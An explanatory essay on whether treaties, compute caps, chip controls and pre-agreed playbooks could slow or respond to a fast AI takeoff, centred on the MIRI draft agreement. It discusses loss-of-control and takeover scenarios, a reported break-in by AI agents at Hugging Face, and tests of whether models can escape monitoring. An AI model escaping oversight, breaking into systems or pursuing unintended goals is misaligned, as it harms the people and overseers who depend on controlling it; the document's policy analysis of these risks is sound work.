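# What slow international institutions can contribute before a fast AI takeoff

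## What is a fast AI takeoff, and what could a slow institution do about one?

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. A fast one would last days to months. Treaties, treaty bodies and intergovernmental forums are slow by comparison, because decisions made through them normally take months or years. They could still play a part if some of what they can contribute can be done before the takeoff starts.

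The range from days to months is wide. Ministers could meet several times during a six-month takeoff, but might manage only a single call during a six-day one.

The British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would design an even better one. The phrase now means a takeoff that AI systems drive by speeding up the research that improves AI. AI companies tend to call this "recursive self-improvement", or RSI. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves that term in *When AI builds itself* for the end point of the process, when an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, and that RSI was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions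 are prepared for".

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It can happen gradually. In one Anthropic scenario, as reported by the news site The Decoder, AI systems build their successors, and rare cases of misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". A sudden takeover is a narrower and worse case, in which AI systems seize decisive power without any warning that people could have acted on. A fast takeoff, whether it lasts days or months, may or may not end in a sudden takeover. Some people conclude from the mere possibility of a sudden takeover that preparation is worth almost nothing.

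### How automated research could shorten the gap between models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the loop that produces a better model. Researchers design a possible improvement and write evaluations to judge it. They build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

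If AI systems do some of those steps, the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at research, so it can take over more of the steps, and the model after it arrives sooner still.

Once a model can do a researcher's work, the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimated that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends could expand the AI workforce 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. At that rate, an AI workforce equivalent to 1,000 researchers would grow to the equivalent of 25,000 after one year and 625,000 after two, even without any improvement in the ability of each AI researcher.

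An explosion isn't guaranteed, because the time between models shrinks only while research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose the first new model takes twelve months and each model doubles the speed of research. If every model needs the same amount of research, the next three take six months, three months and one and a half, and all the models after the second arrive within six months of it. But improvements may get harder to find. If each model needs twice as much research as the one before, every model still takes twelve months.

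Computing power, or compute, is another limit, and OpenAI expects it to matter more as other obstacles are removed. A takeoff lasting months could use compute for new training runs, each of which somebody could in principle stop, but a takeoff lasting days would leave little time for a large training run. It would have to come mostly from changes to existing models, such as better tools, prompts and supporting software. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal Anthropic estimate that such changes already improve efficiency about threefold each year.

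Then there are the parts of research that AI does not speed up. In the discussion of a 2026 post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, one reader put the point with a simple case: if half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and the research needs both halves, then even free and instant coding can at most double the output. More generally, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

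1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

and however large *s* becomes, the result stays below 1/(1 − *p*). With half the work automated the ceiling is 2. With 90% it is 10, and with 99% it is 100. Large gains in coding can therefore coexist with modest gains in overall progress for quite a while, and then the ceiling can lift quickly as AI takes on the last few human tasks. This is one reason why a slow start is weak evidence against a fast finish.

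Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagree about how much faster researchers must work before progress doubles. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood guessed that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast, and that a fortyfold speed-up would yield far more than a doubling.

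### How far this had gone by late 2026

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps by itself. People still set the priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

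According to OpenAI's November figures, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the rise could reflect better delegation. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with an estimated 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves finished models.

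Anthropic instead measures who is in charge of a piece of work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the measure in September. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. It worked alongside people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none. The company reported these numbers about itself, on a new scale, and deciding what counts as "led" takes judgement. Still, such a large rise in five months is hard to explain by loose definitions alone.

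The work left to humans is mostly deciding what to do. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. But there are signs that AI is getting better at these decisions too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude had to pick the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

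The nearest thing to an outside check on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed employees from August to October, and judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. They thought AI might account for about 80% of the speed-up, but they had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about it. They also said that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently.

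A doubling of pace fits two years of progress into one, which is much slower than a takeoff over months, let alone days. It is more consistent with Redwood's guess than with Anthropic's earlier estimate, although the models had improved since that estimate.

Forecasts vary, and none deserves much confidence. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company's plan rather than a prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, wrote on 9 November in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse saw a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown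 University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect in advance or to rule out.

For governments, the earliest forecast dates matter more than how widely the forecasts vary. If a takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028, an ordinary treaty will probably come too late, even if negotiations start now.

### Why international bodies are slow

With few exceptions, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and this requirement for consent causes most of the delay. A diplomat rarely has authority to accept new wording, so the text goes back to the capital, where the foreign, defence and trade ministries have to agree on a position before they send new instructions. Many bodies decide by consensus, which gives every member a veto; in the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members has one. After signing, states must ratify the treaty, often through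 a national legislature that took no part in the talks.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran into nearly all of these. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated it from 1994 to 1996, when India blocked consensus. Its supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996. The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

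Some of this delay is waste, but much of it gives a decision legitimacy, meaning other states' acceptance that an actor has the right to do what it does. A government that has argued over a text for two years and then signed it can't as easily claim that the result was imposed on it.

### Deciding during an event and deciding before it

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to choose a response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. People would not think ten times faster, and many institutions would keep their fixed schedules. A body that has to meet, consult national governments and vote would be in much the same position during a takeoff lasting weeks, and would have no hope of acting in time during one lasting days.

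A rule that takes years to make, however, can be applied in seconds. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is seconds away. In January 2001 two airliners nearly collided over Japan after one crew followed an air traffic controller's contrary instruction. In July 2002 the system and a controller again gave conflicting instructions, and two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, amended its procedures in November 2003, almost three years after the near miss over Japan, to make clear that crews should follow the system over the controller. Pilots can apply that rule in seconds without consulting the agency.

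The example is slightly too favourable to international bodies, because a cockpit alarm is unambiguous and crews rehearse the single manoeuvre it requires. AI has no warning as clear as that. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers whether the company's models of 15 July had crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It published this view on 5 November, nearly four months later. In a takeoff lasting a few months, most of the time to act would have passed by then.

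### What an institution could make beforehand

Proposals for international AI institutions became common in 2023. In May of that year OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. In July Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four models:

- a commission to build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks, on the pattern of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change
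- an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance
- a partnership to develop advanced AI and spread access to it
- a joint project for safety research

The 2023 proposal warned that rapid progress would make it difficult for standards to keep up. Its eight functions for institutions include setting standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, but not emergency response. It was designed largely for a world in which institutions would keep operating as the technology developed. A fast takeoff, lasting days or months, makes what institutions finish beforehand more important.

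Prevention is the most ambitious use of that time. States would agree to stop any dangerous training run, meaning one that could produce a model able to start a takeoff or escape control. Some people inside the companies want something similar. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, and Anthropic has said that the world should have the option of a pause. Prevention would work only if inspectors could recognise a dangerous run before it finished, whether by a compute threshold (a limit on the number of computing operations used in training, above which a rule applies) or by some better sign. Every capable state and company would also have to take part, and the work must not simply move elsewhere. OpenAI saw such a shift in August 2026. After it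 restricted work on its Astra model, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59% within a week, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

If prevention fails or is never agreed, governments could at least decide in advance how they will react. A playbook is a plan for who does what when a stated event occurs, and its trigger is the event or measurement that puts it into effect. The Überlingen rule is a small playbook. Relying on a playbook for AI means assuming that somebody will notice the trigger in time, that the real event will be similar enough to the one the drafters imagined, and that governments will keep their promises under pressure.

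Prior authorisation requires less from the group during the event. An international body permits a kind of action in advance, so that one government, or a few, can act at national speed without waiting for a vote. Someone must have the means to act, such as the legal power and technical ability to shut down a data centre within hours. Other states must also continue to accept the permission when a government uses it against their own companies. It is also hard to draft a permission broad enough to cover the case that matters without inviting abuse.

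Shared situational awareness, the last of the four contributions, means governments holding the same reliable facts about AI capabilities and about incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It matters because playbooks and prior authorisations need triggers, and governments that disagree about the facts will disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. But it depends on companies disclosing those facts. CSET says the public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. Even METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, and a rival government is likely to be refused even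 more firmly.

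## Can an international agreement stop the training run that would start a takeoff?

The most detailed proposal for an agreement to stop dangerous training runs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for them. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft followed in May 2026, and a conference version appeared under the original title that July (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The drafters call their numbers best guesses that would need further study before anyone signed.

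The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system, so Article I also commits states not to allow work that would bring it materially closer. The drafters want the halt to come before anyone builds an AI that can automate AI research, and so before a takeoff could begin.

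### What the MIRI draft would require

Article II sets the limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual sums that chips do during training:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must report the run, wait for approval and use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model. For further training of a model that already existed when the agreement took effect, the ban starts at 10²³.

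The upper limit is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of many of these models, so no government could recall them. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop people from improving those models much.

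The United States and China would lead the coalition. Under Article III, they would be the first, and perhaps only, members of an Executive Council that would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, subject to either country's veto. If waiting would be dangerous, the Director-General could change a compute threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

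Article IV covers training runs in the middle band. Before starting, the developer gives the technical body supervised access to all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.

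Developers could avoid these rules by training somewhere else, so Articles V to VII deal with chips. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into declared facilities that inspectors can reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. States would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is fairly practical because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

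Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Article VII allows for cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared jobs to see whether the results match. Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from inference, the running of a finished model. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange far more data in training than in inference, so slow network cables can confine a cluster to inference. If inspectors cannot verify what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

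Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would let people build the same model with less computing power. Article X protects whistleblowers and lets states request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to grant access after the Council approved the visit. Articles XI and XII cover disputes and action against violators. Under Article XIII, the technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review every three years. Article XV requires 12 months' notice from any state that wants to leave, during which the others could act to ensure that it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence.

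### A gentler design, built on access to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had earlier proposed two institutions that would license large training runs without banning them. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, check compliance and spread access to the technology, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce those standards, because its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material to states outside IAEA safeguards.

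This lever is attractive because chips go out of date. A state that stockpiled them would fall behind within a few years, which gives it a continuing reason to stay in good standing. The supply chain is also narrower than the nuclear one. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the main nuclear export group controls. A first registry of chips could rely on reports from just six companies. Later chips might prove their location by answering a coded signal within an expected time, or might stop working unless a digital permission is regularly renewed.

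Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Leaving China out would make the agency easier to start but less useful against a takeoff, because the agreement would affect China only through its chip supply, and China could still train whatever its remaining chips allowed. For this reason, the MIRI draft centres on both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

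The two designs also differ in how they treat a large run. Under Belfield's proposal, a run above 10²⁶ FLOP would require risk assessment, outside testing and perhaps eventually approval. A regulator could refuse a run it thought too risky, but it would need a way to recognise the risk. The MIRI draft would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP, so the regulator would not have to judge how risky the run was.

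### Why a slow body can do this work

As with the collision-avoidance rule for airline crews, countries may take years to agree on a compute threshold, but inspectors could then apply it to each training run without new negotiations. The IAEA already works this way, monitoring more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, under agreements mostly made before its current inspectors joined.

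In the middle band of the MIRI draft, delay works in favour of safety. A run can't begin until inspectors from both countries sign, so the developer has to wait if the two governments quarrel or take three months to reply. A rule that let runs go ahead unless somebody objected in time would reward whoever moved fastest. Large runs also last long enough to inspect. Belfield observes that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large share of a company's computing power during training.

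The inspectors have to be in place first. Belfield points out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, took until the early 1970s to agree on its model inspection arrangements.

The draft still leaves a few decisions to be made during a crisis, and these are its weak points. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Council, so while the United States and China are its only members, either could block an inspection of its own data centres. The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. The thirty-day limit on emergency changes is also weak, because either power could let a tighter threshold lapse just as the threshold began to constrain it.

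### How long a fixed cap would last

A compute threshold limits the number of operations used to train a model, although the danger depends on what the model can do. Regulators would rather limit ability directly, but Scher and colleagues note that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, whereas an inspector can count the operations in advance.

But the same number of operations produces more ability every year, as researchers find better training methods and data. The draft uses an estimate from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), a later paper with Ho as lead author, estimated a factor of about six.

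Suppose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP takes effect today and nobody changes it. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, after *t* years the largest lawful run will be equivalent to a run of 10²⁴ × *g*ᵗ FLOP at today's efficiency.

| | Threefold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 1 year, the cap permits what would have taken | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| After 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
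| After 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Time to make up a hundredfold gap | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |

The hundredfold gap between the MIRI cap and 10²⁶ FLOP matters because many frontier models are now trained with less than 10²⁶. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this amount, including some that set new performance marks. With sixfold gains a year, a cap of 10²⁴ adopted at the end of 2026 would permit equally capable models by the middle of 2029. If a model had needed only 10²⁵, the cap would permit an equally capable one after about fifteen months.

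The disclosure was narrower than some readers took it to be. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it really bad news for most agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" in the disclosure means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more compute. Nesov guessed that one of them used about 3 × 10²⁶, and thought that newer methods might achieve the same result with 10²⁶. These are an outsider's estimates, but they leave the problem largely unchanged, because the strongest models of 2026 may be only about a hundredfold above the cap.

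Existing law has the same problem, although its compute threshold is higher. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Anthropic had accepted 10²⁶ as a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, although it expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most rivals' models. In 2024, Belfield had expected the threshold to rise over time so that it would continue to cover only a few frontier systems.

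An efficiency gain of sixfold a year may be too pessimistic an estimate for a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, developers working under the cap would gain less than the table implies. But progress can also come in jumps. By the draft's figures, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary operations 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years' progress at the older rate.

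### Lowering the cap, or measuring something else

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap each year. The technical body could propose this without a new treaty, and it could use its tests of new models to estimate roughly how much to lower it. To offset sixfold annual gains, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.7 × 10²³ after one year and 2.8 × 10²² after two. After 2.6 years it would reach 10²², the level at which monitoring begins now.

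By then the limit on unmonitored chips would be far too high. The drafters calculate that sixteen H100s, which anyone could keep outside the declared facilities, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After the first year of cuts to the cap, the same chips could reach it in four months, and after the second year, in under three weeks. Governments would have to track ever smaller clusters and eventually ordinary consumer computers. The drafters doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

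Another remedy is to limit a measure that tracks ability more closely than compute does. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls when methods improve as well as when compute grows, so limiting it would catch some of the progress that a compute cap misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal but objected that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code or solve scientific problems.

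That stage can change a model's abilities a lot. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss could therefore lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might bring its own safety risks. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building the next system, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories.

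Those tests are useful for deciding whether to use a model or train a stronger one. They can't prevent the first dangerous model, because it has to be trained before anyone can test it. For an agreement meant to prevent that training, compute remains the best thing to measure in advance, provided that something else slows the growth in capability per operation.

### Why the draft restricts research

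The draft responds with Article VIII, which covers research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose systems or sharply reduce the compute they need. It also covers ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify such work as either controlled or prohibited. States would have to monitor controlled work, and nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

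Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They argue for it here because, by the arithmetic above, if states limit only the number of operations, AI will keep getting more capable as methods improve. As precedents, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default, whoever produced it, and the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

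Enforcement would rely heavily on people. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, with perhaps a few hundred essential to frontier work. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. American and Chinese auditors could also work inside high-risk organisations. An unfamiliar technique in a monitored training run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. These methods might well expose a programme employing hundreds of people, but the drafters accept that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

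This part of the draft is outdated because it verifies research by watching researchers, and AI agents now do a growing share of the work. An inspector can interview an engineer, but can't tell from outside whether ten thousand copies of a model are running experiments or answering customers. The drafters wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to advance superintelligence much. Once a model could substantially automate AI development, they added, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft contains. The July 2026 version kept the claim that the agreement would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", which is hard to accept without those stronger controls on inference.

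### Takeoffs driven by software alone

The hardest case for any compute threshold is a takeoff in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without more chips or a run large enough to break the rule. A takeoff lasting only days would probably have to happen this way. The 10²³ limit on further training of older models would block some of the changes, and the research ban would forbid others. But the draft's list of approved techniques applies to training, and its definition of the methods behind frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting. The drafters do want the research limits to cover inference algorithms too, but compliance would be very hard to check on a chip licensed for inference.

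A cap on research compute might do more. New ideas need testing, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays fixed, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. If regulators also cut research compute to a tenth, progress is only about 26% faster than it was originally. The exponents are rough, and in this model enough extra labour can always make up for missing chips, so a cap would slow a takeoff without ruling it out. Still, a government with no plan would most want a slower takeoff. Tadepalli also argues that growth in research compute accounts for much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that AI itself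 accounts for less than half, compared with METR's estimate of about 80%. If so, restricting research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

Enforcing such a cap requires knowing what each company uses its chips for. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job along with its user, model and data, and then publish the share of compute that goes to improving AI capabilities. In their illustration, that share drops from 66% to 20%, with 51% of compute serving customers. They argue that determined cheating would defeat simple logging, but that further auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That error would be tolerable for slowing a company down, but much less so for enforcing a treaty that bans capabilities research outright, since 6% of a very large company's chips can run a great many experiments.

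It is unclear how far AI could advance through software alone. If many new methods help only in very large training runs, AI systems limited to a fixed stock of chips would run out of useful improvements sooner. Davidson agrees that this makes a software-only takeoff less likely, but he thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

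### Secret projects and open defiance

Large data centres are hard to hide. The drafters think intelligence services could use size and power consumption to find any site with more than 100,000 H100s, and probably those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

At the chip speed the drafters assume, a hidden site with a thousand H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁵ in about four months. Ten thousand could reach 10²⁶, the ceiling for most of 2026's Claude models, in the same time. So in 2026 a secret project aiming for the frontier would probably need a site that intelligence services could find. But if efficiency improved sixfold over the following year, about 1,700 chips could achieve the same result, which is near the sizes at which the drafters lose confidence in detection. In the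 discussion of Kaplan's figures on backslashN's page, another reader drew the same conclusion about a different proposal, Plan A, saying that its pause can't last as long if covert projects are easier than its designers assumed.

Open defiance would be quicker. A government that expelled the inspectors from a declared site with 100,000 H100s could in principle complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, and would be unlikely to give the 12 months' notice that Article XV requires. The drafters considered preventing this by destroying the chips and the factories, after which a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on detection and the other parties' response. Expelling the inspectors would very likely alert the other parties, but the warning would be only some days or weeks, and its value depends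 on whether anybody can act in that time.

### Do treaties change what states do?

All of this assumes that governments would usually keep their word, and the general record is discouraging. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies of treaties' effects and pools the 82 of higher quality in a meta-analysis. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. Treaties in other areas, including security, human rights and the environment, mostly failed. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that showed potential to make treaties more effective.

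An average across such different treaties is only a rough guide to any one of them. A government that breaks a human rights treaty mostly harms its own people, so other members lose little by ignoring the violation. A secret attempt at superintelligence would threaten every other party, which gives them a much stronger motive to watch and object. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a declaration of principles will restrain AI companies. It also supports Belfield's approach in one respect, because an agreement that grants or withholds chips is partly a trade agreement and includes its own means of enforcement. The MIRI draft likewise includes a presumption against selling AI chips to any state outside the coalition.

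The NPT is a closer comparison, and the evidence for it is better. Comparing how many members and non-members have nuclear weapons would mislead, because states that don't want them have the least reason not to join. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) used a statistical method that allows for this self-selection, and still found that states which had ratified the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. No such method can remove every hidden difference between states that join and states that don't, but the result is still evidence that a security treaty with inspections can restrain governments on a matter they care about intensely.

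Part of that success should carry over to AI. Both technologies depend on scarce, expensive equipment that inspectors can count, and both let a state gain access to peaceful uses by accepting inspection.

Physics makes nuclear material easier to control than AI compute. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. If that amount had shrunk sixfold a year, as the compute needed for a given AI model may be doing, it would have fallen to about 4 kilograms after one year and 700 grams after two. No inspectorate has had to deal with a trend like that. Most NPT members also agreed only to forgo weapons they had never had, whereas an AI agreement would require the United States and China to halt a profitable industry at home. That makes it more like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922,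 under which the great powers scrapped dozens of warships.

Treaties also differ in how many failures the world could survive. The NPT has 191 parties, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. Most people would still call the treaty a success. Scher and colleagues reject that standard for superintelligence because they believe a single violation could be fatal. If they are right, evidence that treaties make violations less likely falls well short of what their agreement needs, but it is enough for the more modest purpose of delaying a takeoff. They estimate that a pause binding only the United States and China would last a couple of years before the next country caught up, and a delay of that length would be worth having even if the agreement eventually failed.

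## Can states agree their responses before a takeoff begins?

If states never agree to stop dangerous training runs, or if one breaks such an agreement, the others may have only days or weeks to respond. A playbook agreed beforehand could save much of that time. Stock exchanges already have one for market crashes. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes. In March 2020 the exchanges applied this rule on four days without having to meet first.

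### The parts of a playbook

A complete playbook has a trigger, a decision-maker, an action, a time limit and a way to stand down. In the trading halt, the trigger is the 7% fall. The exchanges are the decision-makers, although they have no discretion under the rule, and the action is to stop trading. The time limit is 15 minutes, after which an auction sets new prices and trading resumes.

AI makes every part harder. Suppose the United States, China and a few other states want to prepare for AI systems starting to improve AI by themselves. They might agree to respond once AI agents have trained a model that is better than they are at AI research, with no person directing the main steps. People can recognise an event like that more easily than they can agree on a score for research speed. To make sure the states find out, the company would have to report the event within six hours, and outside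 evaluators working at the company could report it too. But a company could avoid triggering the agreement by paying an engineer to click "approve" at each step.

The decision-maker could be a duty officer in the government of the company's home country. The officer would have twelve hours to confirm or reject the report, and silence would count as confirmation. This default matters because an official who is afraid of being wrong will usually ask for more data. In most international bodies, a member that stalls can block all action, but under this rule stalling would start the response.

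The action is a freeze on research. The company stops training the new model and takes its agents off AI research, but keeps serving customers with older models and preserves its logs for inspectors. Every other developer with comparable systems does the same, because no government would hold back its own company while a rival continued.

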